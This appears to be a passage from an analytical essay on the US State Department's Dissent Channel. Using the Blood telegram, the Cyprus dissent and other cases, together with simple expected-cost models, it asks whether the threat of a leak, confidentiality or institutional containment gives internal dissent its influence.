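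Rogers telephoned Kissinger about the telegram at 9:35 that morning, a few hours after it arrived. Kissinger had not seen it. Rogers was furious that the consulate had "given it lots of distribution so it will probably leak". Kissinger thought it would probably get to Senator Ted Kennedy, a Democrat and a critic of the administration's policy in South Asia, and added, "Somebody gives him cables." Rogers was sure it would. He said the department was trying to get back as many copies as it could. Kissinger promised to keep the telegram from Nixon until the President had given a speech on the war in Southeast Asia the next day, and then said, "Unless it hits the wires I will hold it." Rogers wanted the department's answers ready to go out at the same time as the news stories.

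The Dhaka Tribune's *How Nixon, Kissinger reacted to the Blood telegram* (2023) mistakenly prints this conversation with Nixon as the caller. The official volume identifies the caller as Rogers, and Kissinger's offer to hide the telegram from the President would make no sense if he were talking to Nixon.

Kissinger's line about the wires is the part of the call that best supports the view that exposure gives a memo its force. He was willing to keep twenty officials' charge of moral bankruptcy from the President as long as it stayed private, and only publication would have changed his mind. The fear was also well grounded. By Kissinger's account, Kennedy had already telephoned him about other leaked cables. In a White House recording transcribed by the University of Virginia Press, Rogers was still worried in December that Kennedy might stir up trouble over South Asia.

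A useful comparison is the telegram from the American embassy in Islamabad that reached Washington about a quarter of an hour after Blood's. It was classified Secret, with tighter limits on who could see it. The embassy agreed with Blood that the crackdown had probably made the break-up of Pakistan inevitable, and suggested that Nixon express "disquietude" in a private letter to Yahya. Rogers did not mention this telegram in the published part of the call. The comparison is imperfect, because the embassy was much politer and still regarded the killings as Pakistan's internal affair. Rogers complained about both the insult and the risk of a leak, and may simply have been angrier about the insult.

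### What the fear produced

Nothing in the official volume suggests that fear of a leak moved Rogers or Kissinger toward the signers' position. The department replied to Dacca on 7 April, in a telegram that Rogers approved. It noted that reports of atrocities conflicted and listed its spokesman's public statements since the crackdown. One statement expressed concern about loss of life, but none addressed the atrocities that Blood's post had reported.

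The Dhaka Tribune says the telegram led Nixon to change his stance, and cites a public American appeal for a ceasefire the next day. Even if the telegram prompted that appeal, it was a small concession. Rogers had said he wanted public answers ready for the newspapers, and the appeal would have given them one without changing how the United States treated Yahya. The Foreign Service Journal (2017) concludes that the dissent had no effect on policy.

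The telegram leaked to the press, according to Blood. A couple of weeks later, as he remembered it, he got word to ask for a transfer, and he left Dacca in June. In Washington, Joseph Sisco, the assistant secretary for the region, blamed him for leaking the message or at least for classifying it too low. Blood's career never fully recovered, though the diplomats' association gave him an award for dissent that year, which Rogers had to present.

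A transcript released in 2026 makes it less certain that Blood was removed as punishment for the leak, or for the danger of one. The National Security Archive (2026) describes a call in which Kissinger told Nixon that the consul in Dacca wanted a public statement condemning the West Pakistanis for genocide, and Nixon answered, "I want him out of the job." The archive dates the call to March 1971 but also identifies the cable as the Blood telegram, which did not exist until 6 April. If the date is right, Kissinger must have been describing an earlier report, perhaps Blood's 28 March cable headed "Selective genocide". Nixon would then have ordered the removal because of what Blood had written in private, before the dissent telegram. Kissinger's memoirs, however, present the transfer as a result of the dissent. Until someone establishes the date, Blood's removal is much weaker evidence of a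 fear of leaks than the call between Rogers and Kissinger.

The administration had what it considered strong reasons for refusing to condemn Pakistan. Yahya was secretly carrying messages between Washington and Beijing, and Kissinger later said the public silence was necessary to protect "our sole channel to China". He also told Nixon that a condemnation would set off anti-American riots in West Pakistan, according to IANS's *1971 tapes US refused to condemn Pakistan* (2026). The administration may have thought an angry speech by Ted Kennedy would do less harm than losing the channel or provoking riots.

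### When the threat is strong enough

A leader can fear a leak and still refuse to give way, so the size of the fear matters. Suppose the leader can either ignore a memo, in which case the chance of a leak is p0, or accept it, in which case the chance is p1. Let E be the harm to the leader from exposure, such as embarrassment, lost votes or trouble with Congress, and let c be the harm from accepting the memo. All four values are the leader's own estimates, and E and c must be in the same units.

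If the leader ignores the memo, the expected cost is p0 × E. If the leader accepts it, the expected cost is c + p1 × E, because an accepted memo can leak too. Leaving aside any effect of the argument itself, the leader gives way when accepting is cheaper, which means when

(p0 − p1) × E > c

Suppose the chance of a leak is 0.4 if the leader ignores the memo and 0.1 if the leader accepts it, and exposure would do the leader 10 units of harm. Accepting the memo then reduces the expected harm from a leak by 0.3 × 10, or 3 units. The leader will accept a change that does 2 units of harm and refuse one that does 5. A memo asking for a meeting or a softer public statement might therefore succeed where a memo asking for a new war policy fails, even if leaking either would be equally damaging.

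Even if refusing the Dacca signers had guaranteed a leak and conceding had prevented one, fear of exposure would have justified a concession only if a leak would have hurt the administration more than losing its opening to China. A leak of the telegram also would not have been the first report of the killings. The consulate was evacuating hundreds of Americans that week, and Blood expected some of them to go to Congress and the press as soon as they got home. Keeping the telegram secret could hide only that the government's own officials agreed with the evacuees.

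Leaders can also try to change the values in the inequality instead of choosing between its two options. Rogers and Kissinger tried to lower p0 by limiting distribution and calling back copies, and to lower E by preparing answers for the press. This is a serious difficulty for the exposure view, because a leader who fears a leak can tighten secrecy without changing the policy. It also leads to the main objection to the view, that leaks destroy the trust a private channel needs.

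The Dacca case, however, may make the threat look weaker than it usually is. Historians know about the fear of a leak only because Kissinger had his calls transcribed and the transcripts were later released. If a less stubborn leader quietly changed a policy to keep a memo out of the papers, the memo would not make the news, and the leader would have every reason to credit its argument for the change. The threat may have worked in cases that nobody can now identify. That possibility is a reason not to dismiss the view because of one failure, but it is not evidence that the view is right.

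### How many people should sign

Extra signers make a leak more likely. Suppose each signer independently has a 1% chance of leaking an ignored memo. The chance that none of five signers leaks it is 0.99^5, or about 95%, which leaves a 5% risk of a leak. With 51 signers, as on the Syria cable, the risk is 40%. With 1,000, roughly the number on the travel-ban message, it is over 99.9%.

It does not follow that 1,000 signers have the most leverage. A leak that is certain whether or not the leader gives way provides none, because p0 − p1 is then zero and the leader gets nothing in return for a concession. Suppose that accepting the memo satisfies most signers and cuts each one's chance of leaking from 1% to 0.2%. With the cost of exposure still at 10, the results are:

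| Signers | Chance of a leak if ignored | Chance of a leak if accepted | Difference, in percentage points | Highest cost the leader would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 1.0% | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 51 | 40.1% | 9.7% | 30.4 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 86.6% | 33.0% | 53.6 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 86.5% | 13.5 | 1.4 |

With these numbers, the threat is strongest at about 200 signers. Beyond that it weakens, because with so many people somebody will probably leak the memo even if the leader agrees to everything. The exact peak depends on the invented percentages, but there will be a peak whenever each signer might leak an accepted memo and is more likely to leak an ignored one.

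Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec (2014), in *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*, reached a related result in a different way. In their model, a potential whistleblower can, at some loss to themselves, tell a higher court that a lower court is disobeying it. The whistleblower's presence can make the lower court more obedient. But the warnings are most informative when they are rare, and past a certain point more whistleblowing reduces compliance.

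The signer calculation is crude. It treats signers as independent, but they are often friends who share the same frustration and may decide together to talk to a reporter. It leaves out everyone else who sees the memo. It also holds the damage from exposure, E, fixed, whereas Cassidy thought the number of names on the Syria cable was itself newsworthy. A protest by 1,000 diplomats is a bigger story than one by five, so a larger E may make up for some of the leverage that a long list of signers loses.

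The harm from exposure may also depend on what the leader did. "Officials protested and the Secretary changed course" is a milder headline than "Officials protested and the Secretary ignored them". A leak that is certain whatever the leader does therefore removes all leverage only if both headlines are equally harmful. If the first does the leader 4 units of harm and the second does 10, the leader still has a reason to make a concession that does up to 6 units of harm.

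Finally, E can be negative. Some leaders gain by defying their own officials, because their supporters distrust those officials and enjoy the fight. The White House's public scorn for the diplomats who opposed the travel ban looks like an example, though it could have been just irritation. If exposure is worth 10 to such a leader, the left side of the inequality in the first example becomes −3. A leader who would have made a small change on its merits, for a benefit of 2, now does better to refuse it and hope that the memo leaks. Officials who want such a leader to change the policy should try hard to keep their memo secret.

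## The case that secrecy gives a dissent memo its force

Defenders of confidentiality would advise every dissenter to keep the memo confidential, whoever the leader is. They think a memo is most persuasive when nobody outside the department expects to read it. The author can be blunt, and the leader can change course without appearing to give in. A leak removes both advantages and makes leaders warier of the next memo.

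### What a leak does to advice

Kopp describes good policymaking as a "sequence of honesty". Diplomats report candidly, analysts reach conclusions that nobody has fixed in advance, and officials debate the options in confidence. A dissent memo belongs to that debate and is meant for a few senior officials who can test its reasoning. Kopp argues that once many people have signed a memo and a newspaper has printed it, its real audience is the public, and it becomes a political statement valued mainly for its number of signatures. Partisans use it as ammunition, and diplomats who enter such fights "will almost surely lose".

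The travel-ban message fits this description. The White House's best-known response was about the signers' loyalty and ignored their reasons. But a private memo might have been no more persuasive to a president who had campaigned on the policy.

Kopp also describes how fear of leaks damaged honest reporting during the Vietnam War. Lars Hydle, a young officer at the Saigon embassy in 1967, recalled superiors warning that negative reports had to be suppressed in case they reached the press. The journalist David Halberstam said that this kind of suppression encouraged officers to leak to reporters like him. Diplomats can't break this cycle of suppression and leaks just by keeping quiet in public, as Kopp recommends, because their leaders also have to accept bad news.

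Jeremy Shapiro (2016) argues in *Speaking Nonsense to Power* that leaks also hurt diplomats who had nothing to do with them. He had worked at the State Department until 2013 and wrote this about a week after the Syria cable became public. Presidents have to worry about public opinion, he says, and they take each leak as a sign that the department's staff either do not understand this or do not care. They respond by enlarging the White House's own foreign policy staff and keeping the State Department out of decisions. He thinks the 51 signers must have known that the cable would leak and probably wanted it to. If he is right, a leak meant to win influence over Syria policy reduced the department's influence over other policies too.

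Shapiro does not name a decision from which a president excluded the department because of a leak. He traces the pattern back at least to Nixon, but Nixon began moving foreign policy into the White House under Kissinger in early 1969, more than a year before the Cambodia letter. Diplomats who have lost their say also have more reason to leak, so the exclusion could come before the leaks. Still, the harm he describes is plausible, and anyone who looks only at what happened to the policy disputed in the leaked memo would miss it.

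Shapiro's account of Syria also makes it doubtful that a secret cable would have worked better. Officials had been proposing limited strikes since 2011, and he had spent months on "half-baked ideas" of that kind. In his view, Obama rejected them because nobody could explain how they would lead to peace. Russia and Iran had answered each American escalation with more help for Assad. Obama already knew the argument, so secrecy would not have made the cable more persuasive.

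Steve Walker, who took part in the Bosnia protest of 1993, gave a similar reason for not using the Dissent Channel. "They were already aware of our views," he told The Foreign Service Journal (1994), adding that he would have written if he had something new to contribute. A private argument has its best chance when it includes something leaders have not already considered and rejected.

### A leaked argument against leaks

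In February 2017, three weeks after the travel-ban message leaked, acting State Department legal adviser Richard Visek sent the new Secretary of State, Rex Tillerson, a four-page memo on protecting privileged information. Kristian, in *The State Department wrote a memo on the danger of leaks*, quotes the memo's main argument, that a leak "chills the willingness of senior government officials to seek robust and candid advice". Visek recommended the Dissent Channel as an alternative to leaking. He also wrote that the department needed a reputation for "engaging responsibly" in policy debates to influence them.

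Someone gave the memo to the Washington Post columnist Josh Rogin by the end of that month. In November 2024, amid the dissents over Gaza, HuffPost obtained a department email about the danger of leaks to the outlet.

The Yeshiva World's *State Department Writes Anti-leak Memo, Which Promptly Leaks*, a reprint of Rogin's column, reports that officials believed a crackdown was already under way. They said Tillerson's office had stopped circulating detailed accounts of his meetings with foreign officials and had shortened the list of people allowed into the daily senior staff meeting. One official had been told to ask for policy guidance by phone or in person because an email might leak. The department's spokesman would not confirm any of this.

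If the officials were right, Tillerson was treating his own staff the way Shapiro says presidents treat the whole department. That would also make private dissent worse, because officials who don't know what the Secretary told a foreign minister will struggle to show it was a mistake. But several officials also told Rogin that they could not affect policy through normal channels. Tillerson himself was missing key meetings, so more secrecy would not have given their memos a more influential reader.

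Visek argued that officials may stop asking for advice if they expect to read it in the newspaper. Nicholas Burns received such advice as the department's third-ranking official under George W. Bush, a post whose holder gets a copy of each dissent cable. According to the Congressional Research Service, Burns stressed that all these messages must stay confidential so that officials can discuss policy internally. Recipients have an obvious interest in keeping criticism of their decisions private. But a private memo has to persuade them, so it matters if leaks make them less willing to listen.

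### What the channel's own officials report

Berndt and Holzer think confidentiality helps dissenters too, by allowing "more honesty and candor". They warn that a leaked cable can become a political weapon against dissenters as well as senior officials. By their account, leaders respond to dissent cables by working the arguments into discussions already under way, beginning a policy review, or changing the timetable for carrying out a decision. They say recent cables have led to new policies and changed parts of existing ones. Other cables failed at the time but influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later.

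These modest claims fit what many dissenters request. Berndt and Holzer point out that some cables object only to how the department is carrying out a policy, and others ask for a second look before a decision becomes final. A leader can often grant such a request without admitting a mistake, and outsiders may never notice. Anyone who counts only reversed policies will therefore underestimate the channel's influence.

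But Berndt and Holzer do not identify any cable that had these effects. Recent cables remain classified, so outsiders cannot compare what a dissenter requested with what the department did next. Berndt and Holzer know the channel from the inside, far better than most of its critics, but they are also defending their employer. John Naland, who reviewed 20 years of dissent messages while working for the Policy Planning Staff in 1991, was less confident. He told The Foreign Service Journal that the channel was very valuable but it was "hard to tell" whether the messages had a clear impact. Naland was describing older files, so the channel may have become more effective since.

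Outsiders may eventually be able to check. History News Network's *Department of State's Dissent Channel Revealed* explains that, since 2016, agencies can no longer withhold a document for being part of their internal deliberations once it is 25 years old. A cable from 2021 will reach that age in 2046, though the department could still keep it classified on other grounds.

The department brushed aside some of the older cables that have become public. In 1974 an officer in Honduras complained of "blatantly illegal" requests from Congress, such as smuggling gemstones in a diplomatic pouch and having embassy staff find women for visiting congressmen. The department answered that its guidance on congressional travel was "adequate".

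Influence that takes years is even harder to confirm. Like Rubin, Edmund McWilliams wrote in The Foreign Service Journal in 2013 about a dissent he had sent. He believes his, from the Jakarta embassy, "laid the groundwork" for suspending American military aid to Indonesia. The suspension came in 1999, after great brutality in East Timor, which had just voted for independence, and that violence alone could explain the decision. McWilliams also blames his dissents for the critical evaluations that ended his diplomatic career.

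### Three dissents that had some effect in private

Bird described more than 20 early cables. In one case the dissenters got what they asked for, in another they won an exception to a policy, and in a third they changed a Secretary of State's mind for a while. He mentioned no leak in any of these three cases.

The one cable whose request was granted came from Panama. Its author warned that the Pan-American Highway was dangerous enough for American travellers to need warning signs, and the signs went up. The cable reported a local hazard and proposed a cheap remedy. Bird names no senior official who took up the cause, and it may not have needed one, since hardly anyone had a reason to oppose it.

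Gregory Newell, the Assistant Secretary in charge of policy toward the United Nations, was a determined opponent of the Geneva dissent of 1984. He had decided that American delegations must oppose every proposal for new spending by any UN organisation. An officer in Geneva pointed out that this could work against President Reagan's aims. If someone proposed a UN study of human rights in Soviet-occupied Afghanistan, the Americans would have to oppose it, although the administration would probably have liked to embarrass the Soviet Union. The officer wanted each delegation to decide such votes for itself.

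Newell objected strenuously, but Elliott Abrams, the Assistant Secretary for humanitarian affairs, supported the officer. The dispute went twice to Lawrence Eagleburger and Kenneth Dam, two of the department's most senior officials. They kept Newell's rule but let Jeane Kirkpatrick, the ambassador to the United Nations, make exceptions. The officer had found a case in which the rule defeated its own purpose. Abrams had the same rank as Newell, which probably made the objection harder to ignore. Even so, the delegations did not get the discretion the officer wanted for them.

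The third dissent concerned a much graver question, who would represent Cambodia at the United Nations. The Khmer Rouge, led by Pol Pot, had caused the deaths of well over a million Cambodians before Vietnam invaded and overthrew them in January 1979. Vietnam then installed a government under Heng Samrin. Junior officers at the American mission to the UN drafted the dissent, which opposed voting to seat the Khmer Rouge.

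Donald McHenry, who became ambassador to the UN that September, disagreed with the officers but thought their argument deserved a serious debate, so he helped them redraft it. The new version persuaded Secretary of State Cyrus Vance to change his mind, and the East Asia bureau, under Richard Holbrooke, had to press him hard to change it back. An officer who agreed with the bureau told Bird that rejecting the Khmer Rouge would have alienated friendly governments in Southeast Asia and rewarded Vietnamese aggression. One of Holbrooke's aides supported the dissent, thinking the United States would benefit in the long run from keeping its distance from the Khmer Rouge.

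The United States voted on 21 September 1979 to seat Pol Pot's delegation at the United Nations. Two weeks later, the American ambassador in Beijing defended the vote to Prince Sihanouk, Cambodia's former ruler, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in China to the Department of State*. The ambassador said that the United States did not support Pol Pot, but that abstaining in the credentials committee would have given the seat to Heng Samrin's government. Sihanouk replied that abstaining, as France had done, was less immoral. The General Assembly seated the delegation again the next year, by 74 votes to 35 (The Christian Science Monitor, *Pol Pot's delegation seated again by UN*, 1980).

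Vance's wavering is good evidence that a private argument can move a leader on a major question, though this one did not move him for long. McHenry got the officers a hearing but did not share their view, and Bird names no one of Holbrooke's rank who kept fighting for it. Secrecy may have helped at first by letting Vance reconsider without alarming foreign governments and letting McHenry improve a case he rejected without appearing to oppose the policy. This is an inference, as neither man is on record giving secrecy as a reason.

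A veteran desk officer told Bird that busy officials in Washington did not read cables from embassies. A memo written inside the department made a difference if it required a policymaker to tick yes or no. This helps explain why Abrams and McHenry mattered, since they turned a dissent into something a senior official had to decide.

### A dissent without a senior ally

In 1980 David Trask ran the State Department's historical office, which publishes the official record of American foreign policy. Other officials had decided to re-examine almost two dozen sets of documents that the department had already cleared, or nearly cleared, for publication. They feared that the documents would expose foreign governments' information or cause new diplomatic trouble. Trask could not find anyone to take the objections to this review higher. The Office of the Historian's *No Policy Issue Can Be of Comparable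 Importance* describes how he asked Hodding Carter, an Assistant Secretary, who declined.

Trask used the Dissent Channel on 11 June and asked that the message not go to the officials behind the review. The Policy Planning Staff sent it to them anyway. Trask argued in a series of memos that earlier volumes had caused no such trouble and that the review would delay the series. That autumn the staff's director, Anthony Lake, rejected the appeal and repeated the reviewers' assurance that they would finish promptly. They had planned to print nine volumes by mid-December 1980. None came out that year, and part of the last one did not appear until 1989.

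The Office of the Historian is Trask's old office, so its account may favour Trask, but the publication dates support the warning about delays. The lack of a senior ally may not fully explain the defeat. Carter's deputy had supported Trask at a meeting in June, and the department had a serious reason for caution because its relations with several allies were delicate. Trask also went beyond private persuasion and, on the day of the dissent, told an advisory committee of outside scholars about the review.

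### How much private success owes to fear

A memo can stay secret and still succeed partly because its readers are afraid of a leak. The earlier inequality left out the effect of the argument itself. Let b be the benefit that the argument convinces the leader to expect from the change. With the other terms as before, the leader accepts the memo when

b + (p0 − p1) × E > c

Suppose the change would do the leader 5 units of harm. The leader concludes from the argument that the change would also bring 4 units of benefit, and accepting it would reduce the expected harm from a leak by 3. Neither reason is enough alone, but together they are worth 7, so the leader accepts the change.

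The clearest evidence for private persuasion therefore comes from disputes in which a leak would have done little harm. Geneva is the best example, because few newspapers would have cared about the rules for UN budget votes. The officer's argument and Abrams's support probably explain nearly all of the outcome there. Panama is less clear, because a request for road signs, though not news in itself, would have become news if an American had died on the highway after the department ignored a written warning.

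The Khmer Rouge dissent is even harder to interpret. A story about American diplomats protesting a vote for Pol Pot would have embarrassed Vance, and he may have thought of that without anyone mentioning it. But the vote was public and sure to attract criticism, and the administration cast it anyway. A leak would have revealed only that some of the administration's own officials objected.

Defenders of secrecy can use the same inequality. A leader who changes course after a leak may seem to have surrendered to subordinates, which raises c. If b is 6 and c is 5, the leader accepts the memo in private on its merits. If a leak raises c to 7, the leader refuses, unless refusing would bring even worse publicity. This effect should matter most for the president's own policies, because retreating from them would be most conspicuous. But private dissent also has its weakest record on those policies.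 Bird found no secret cable that overturned one, and Kopp, who wants dissent to stay confidential, says that only a handful of messages have affected policy.

Thomas Boyatt kept his Cyprus dissent secret in 1974, and wrote in The Foreign Service Journal's *In Defense of Dissent* (2016) that the decision had "haunted" him. After the dissent failed, Greece's military rulers staged a coup on the island and Turkey invaded. An attack on the American embassy then killed the ambassador, a friend of Boyatt's. Boyatt thought that going public might well have changed American policy in time to prevent the coup. He also resented that diplomats who talk to the press are accused of leaking, while an administration that does the same calls it "strategic communications".

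In an interview that The Foreign Service Journal (2023) quotes, Boyatt said it was good for a dissent cable to become public because this "forces the bureaucracy to confront its mistakes". He may be too optimistic about what publicity would have achieved in 1974. He needed to sway Kissinger, who had kept American policy toward Pakistan unchanged three years earlier even though the Dacca telegram leaked.

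## The case that the channel exists to keep dissent out of the news

Hannah Gurman, a historian at New York University, thinks the State Department set up the Dissent Channel to stop diplomats like Boyatt from taking their objections to the press, and to look open-minded while doing so. In AFSA's magazine in 2011, she wrote that the channel had done little to change foreign policy in 40 years but had succeeded "at quelling internal dissent in a way that the public could actually support".

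Gurman mostly doubts that a dissent memo can influence a leader, though advocates of exposure and advocates of secrecy both assume it can. She sees publicity as the only real power dissenters have, and thinks they give it up when they file.

### How an outlet could keep people quiet

Without a formal channel, a diplomat who thinks a policy is a disaster and has failed to change it through ordinary memos and meetings can give up, resign or call a reporter. The channel adds an option that requires less sacrifice than resigning and that many colleagues regard as honourable. A diplomat who has written directly to the Secretary of State has at least done something, and may feel less need to do anything else.

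The department can reply without conceding anything, and the rules provide no further step, so an official who keeps protesting after the reply seems to be refusing to accept an answer. Meanwhile, the Secretary can tell Congress and reporters that the department welcomes disagreement and cite the channel as proof. In Salon's *Inside Hillary's plumbers unit* (2010), Gurman describes a trade in which dissenters gave up a public audience and the department promised them a senior audience inside it.

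The department's courtesy to dissenters doesn't show whether it took their dissent seriously or only wanted to keep it out of the news. Kreisberg (1979), in *Your Dissent Channel Memorandum of October 1 1979*, thanked an officer for a "thoughtful" memo on Chile and listed nine recipients, starting with the Secretary. An office with either aim would send the same letter.

The earlier inequality shows what leaders would gain. In its first example, the threat of exposure was worth 3 units, because accepting the memo cut the chance of a 10-unit leak from 0.4 to 0.1. Suppose filing a cable and getting a polite reply satisfies most dissenters, so that the chance of a leak after a refusal drops to 0.15. The threat is now worth only 0.05 × 10, or half a unit. The leader's expected harm from ignoring the memo has fallen from 4 units to 1.5 without any change in policy. The benefit of acting on the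 memo's merits, b, has not changed, so a leader who was open to persuasion still has a reason to act.

According to a review of her book in Foreign Policy In Focus, Gurman also argues that the channel isolates dissenters by hiding their views from the wider foreign policy establishment as well as from the public. Bird gives an example from early 1975, when Samuel Peale, the second-in-command at the embassy in the United Arab Emirates, wrote a cable protesting against the decision to restore relations with Sudan. Assassins had killed two American diplomats there, one of whom had worked with Peale. His ambassador thought the cable unsuitable for the regular channels and suggested the Dissent Channel instead. Peale sent it that way and got what the ambassador called a "typically mealy-mouthed response". Without a separate channel, the ambassador would have had to send the cable, get it changed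 or refuse it. Because it went through the Dissent Channel, fewer people who might have supported Peale saw it. That mattered because the dissents that had some effect in private mostly needed a senior ally.

### How the Vietnam doubters became harmless

Something similar can happen without a formal channel. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, James Thomson (1968) drew on his five years as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House to describe the "domestication of dissenters" among officials who doubted the war. The doubters wanted to stay in the group and their colleagues wanted a clear conscience, so the group made room for their doubts.

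George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, became the in-house devil's advocate. As the war escalated, other officials periodically asked him to give his view. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for righteousness. The others felt they had given the case for restraint a full hearing, and the escalation went ahead. Thomson admits he was flattered when his boss at the White House called him a "favorite dove".

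Thomson also described an "effectiveness" trap. Officials kept quiet on one issue so that people would listen to them on the next, and some stayed quiet for years. The White House used doubters to defend its policy because they knew how to talk to the war's critics. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to put a question mark after the title.

He was writing about former colleagues at the height of the war, two years after leaving the government, and he acknowledged that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent. Still, his account helps Gurman's case in one respect, because nobody in it plans to neutralise Ball. If kindness and habit can contain dissent, then the Dissent Channel might contain it too, whatever its founders intended.

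### What senior officials said about leaks

Gurman thinks the department had press leaks in mind when it created the channel, and there is some good evidence for this. On 21 November 1971, 17 days after the department told its posts to keep dissent in-house, The New York Times suggested that the purpose was to curb leaks. The newspaper was drawing an inference, but William Macomber, who had led the reform, said nearly the same thing. Gurman's later article in The Nation, *The History of the State Department’s Dissent Channel*, quotes him as saying that nobody had pushed harder for the right of dissent, "but we want to keep it in the house".

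Henry Kissinger became Secretary of State in September 1973. Soon afterwards, in the *Telegram From the Department of State to All Diplomatic and Consular Posts*, he urged officers with differing views to send them through "special and controlled channels". In the next sentence he warned that the department could not operate "if dissent is taken to the press".

The leaks continued, and in August 1974 Kissinger complained about them to the leaders of the Open Forum. Smith, Quinn and Vogelgesang replied in October with *Leaks and the Lack of Consensus*. They told him that officers went public out of frustration or because they saw no other way to affect policy, and that officers who had a chance to participate were unlikely to leak even if they disagreed with the decision. Kenneth Quinn, who had not helped to write the memo, disowned this last claim. The memo supports the idea that a hearing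 keeps people quiet, but the hearing it proposed was much more than an outlet and included monthly meetings with Assistant Secretaries and fuller explanations of decisions. The Dissent Channel had been open for two and a half years by then, and it had evidently not been enough.

Ten years later the Open Forum was fighting the Policy Planning Staff over the replies to dissents. John Reinertson, the Open Forum's elected chair, thought the staff's answer to a dissent from Poland about economic sanctions was inadequate, and he said so in a memo directly to the Secretary, George Shultz. The staff found out only after he had sent it, and one of them attributed the quarrel to "a personality clash".

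An Open Forum working group that called itself the Sages' Group then drafted 17 proposals. It wanted the forum's chair to have a separate budget and a seat at the Secretary's staff meetings, and it wanted to print dissents in the forum's classified journal. The group wrote that people had grown cynical and saw the channel as "merely a management tool for letting the system vent bottled-up pressures". The Sages were describing how colleagues saw the channel in 1984, which is weaker than evidence of why the department created it. On 26 June Reinertson criticised the handling of dissents at a general meeting of the forum, and the new head of Policy Planning, Peter Rodman, replied that the channel was working splendidly. Shultz arrived late and, in a short speech, warned against leaking dissents to the press.

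These warnings don't by themselves show that the channel exists to contain dissent, because a Secretary who valued dissent cables and learned from them would also want to keep them out of the papers, for the reasons Kopp and Visek gave. The difference between containment and ordinary confidentiality is whether leaders used what they read, and two cases from the 1970s offer some evidence on that.

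### Boyatt and Cyprus

Thomas Boyatt told diplomats in a 1992 talk (*Ambassador Thomas D. Boyatt*, 1998) that in early 1974 he had seen growing evidence that Greece's military rulers were backing extremists who wanted to overthrow President Makarios of Cyprus. He was sure that Turkey would invade if they succeeded. From February he tried to get the American ambassador in Athens to warn the Greek leader, General Ioannidis, in person. His superiors refused, then weakened the message. In July an embassy officer delivered it to a bishop who was said to know the generals. The coup came on 15 July, and Turkey invaded five days later.

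Boyatt dated his formal dissent memo, *Critique of the Substantive Handling of the Cyprus Crisis*, 9 August 1974, after the coup, though his 2016 column in The Foreign Service Journal reads as though the memo came first. So when he regrets not going public in time to stop the coup, he is regretting his silence about months of ordinary cables. He kept quiet that spring because he believed in fighting inside the State Department, not because of the Dissent Channel.

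The memo opened by noting that Kissinger had asked for views on the crisis, "including dissenting views". It argued that strong warnings could have prevented the coup, and that the United States should now press Turkey as hard as it could to withdraw most of its troops in return for autonomy for the Turkish Cypriots. Turkey attacked again on 14 August and ended up controlling more than a third of the island.

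Kissinger removed Boyatt from the Cyprus job around this time. Gurman says he did so because of the memo, and that other would-be dissenters took the removal as a warning. Boyatt was not sure Kissinger had ever seen the memo. He had also spent half a year fighting the CIA, the Pentagon and two ambassadors, and any of those fights could have led to his removal.

The declassified text shows that the reply took four months and ran to five pages, though Bird had heard that it took five months and only acknowledged receipt. In *Your Dissent Memorandum Critique of the Substantive Handling of the Cyprus Crisis* (1974), Samuel Lewis, the deputy director of the Policy Planning Staff, apologised for the delay and answered Boyatt's main claims. He argued that pressure on Greece might have ended in a war between Greece and Turkey, with the United States in the middle. He called a different view of the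 crisis "legitimate" and then concluded that there appeared to be "no basic disagreement on current policy". Gurman would predict that conclusion, since it closes the matter by denying that there was much to dissent from. The rest of the letter is a real argument, though it came too late for Boyatt to do much with it.

The best evidence for containment came a year later, when a House committee under Otis Pike subpoenaed the memo as part of its investigation of American intelligence failures. Kissinger refused to hand it over in a letter that the State Department published in its official weekly, *The Department of State Bulletin* (1975). He wrote that officers needed a guarantee that their candid criticism would stay privileged, and he reminded the committee that diplomats had been harmed when outsiders went through their reports before, a reference to the McCarthy era.

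But everyone involved already knew who had written the memo, and Boyatt had appeared before the committee twice. He later joked about Kissinger's concern for his anonymity: "If you believe that, you will also believe anything." Kissinger offered to mix Boyatt's paragraphs with other people's and leave out the names. Pike objected that by this standard a dictionary would comply with the subpoena, but the committee accepted the offer by 8 votes to 5.

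Boyatt's career recovered. The Assistant Secretary he had been fighting gave him an excellent evaluation. After a year of senior training, he went to Chile as deputy chief of the embassy, and he later served twice as an ambassador. He credited an "old boy network" that looked after him partly because he had not taken his objections outside. The diplomats' association had given him the first of his two awards for dissent in 1970. Rewards like these, which neither Kissinger nor Nixon had to arrange, may do more than any rule to keep objections private.

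### Purcell and Australia

Arthur Purcell, the labour officer in Melbourne whose embassy punished him for using the channel, fared much worse. His trouble began in July 1976, when he told Ambassador James Hargrove's senior staff that Australia's new Liberal government was handling industrial relations poorly and that Communists did not control the unions. The subject was delicate because the Labor Party, which had lost power eight months before, had hinted that it might close the American listening post at Pine Gap.

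Hargrove held Purcell's next annual report for more than a month, then forwarded it with a note calling it "tendentious". The embassy also wrote a rival report. When Purcell turned to the Dissent Channel, Hargrove tried to convince Washington that Purcell was misusing it. Purcell then received a low rating and sent another dissent to protest against it. The next ambassador, Philip Alston, wrote to Washington that he hoped Purcell would not insist on "exhausting his rights".

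The grievance board found Purcell's use of the channel "entirely appropriate". His rating officer had given three examples of bad judgement, but an expert witness told the board that all three showed good judgement by someone who understood Australian labour better than the rating officer did. The board deplored Alston's attempt to head off the grievance. It also remarked on Purcell's "somewhat 'angular' personality".

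Purcell's story fits Gurman's argument poorly. Purcell used the channel to get around an embassy that was holding back his reports, and the reports reached Washington. Filing did not pacify him, because he kept doing it, and the embassy punished him. Containment should work best when officials trust the approved outlet, and a case like this gives them reason not to. H. Allen "Tex" Harris, who reported on human rights in Argentina, also used the channel and got very poor ratings. By 1984 many officers told Bird that they were afraid of it. An outlet that few people dare to use cannot relieve much discontent, though the fear might keep people quiet by itself.

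### How well the channel contains dissent

Seth Offenbach, in *H-Diplo Article Review*, finds Gurman's 2011 journal article on the channel convincing overall but points out that she never establishes Nixon's role in it. She cites nothing from his presidential archives, and the actions she documents are Macomber's. *The Nation* quotes Nixon raging to Kissinger about disloyal bureaucrats ("We never fire anybody"), but that shows only that he wanted to punish dissenters, which he could have done without giving them a channel.

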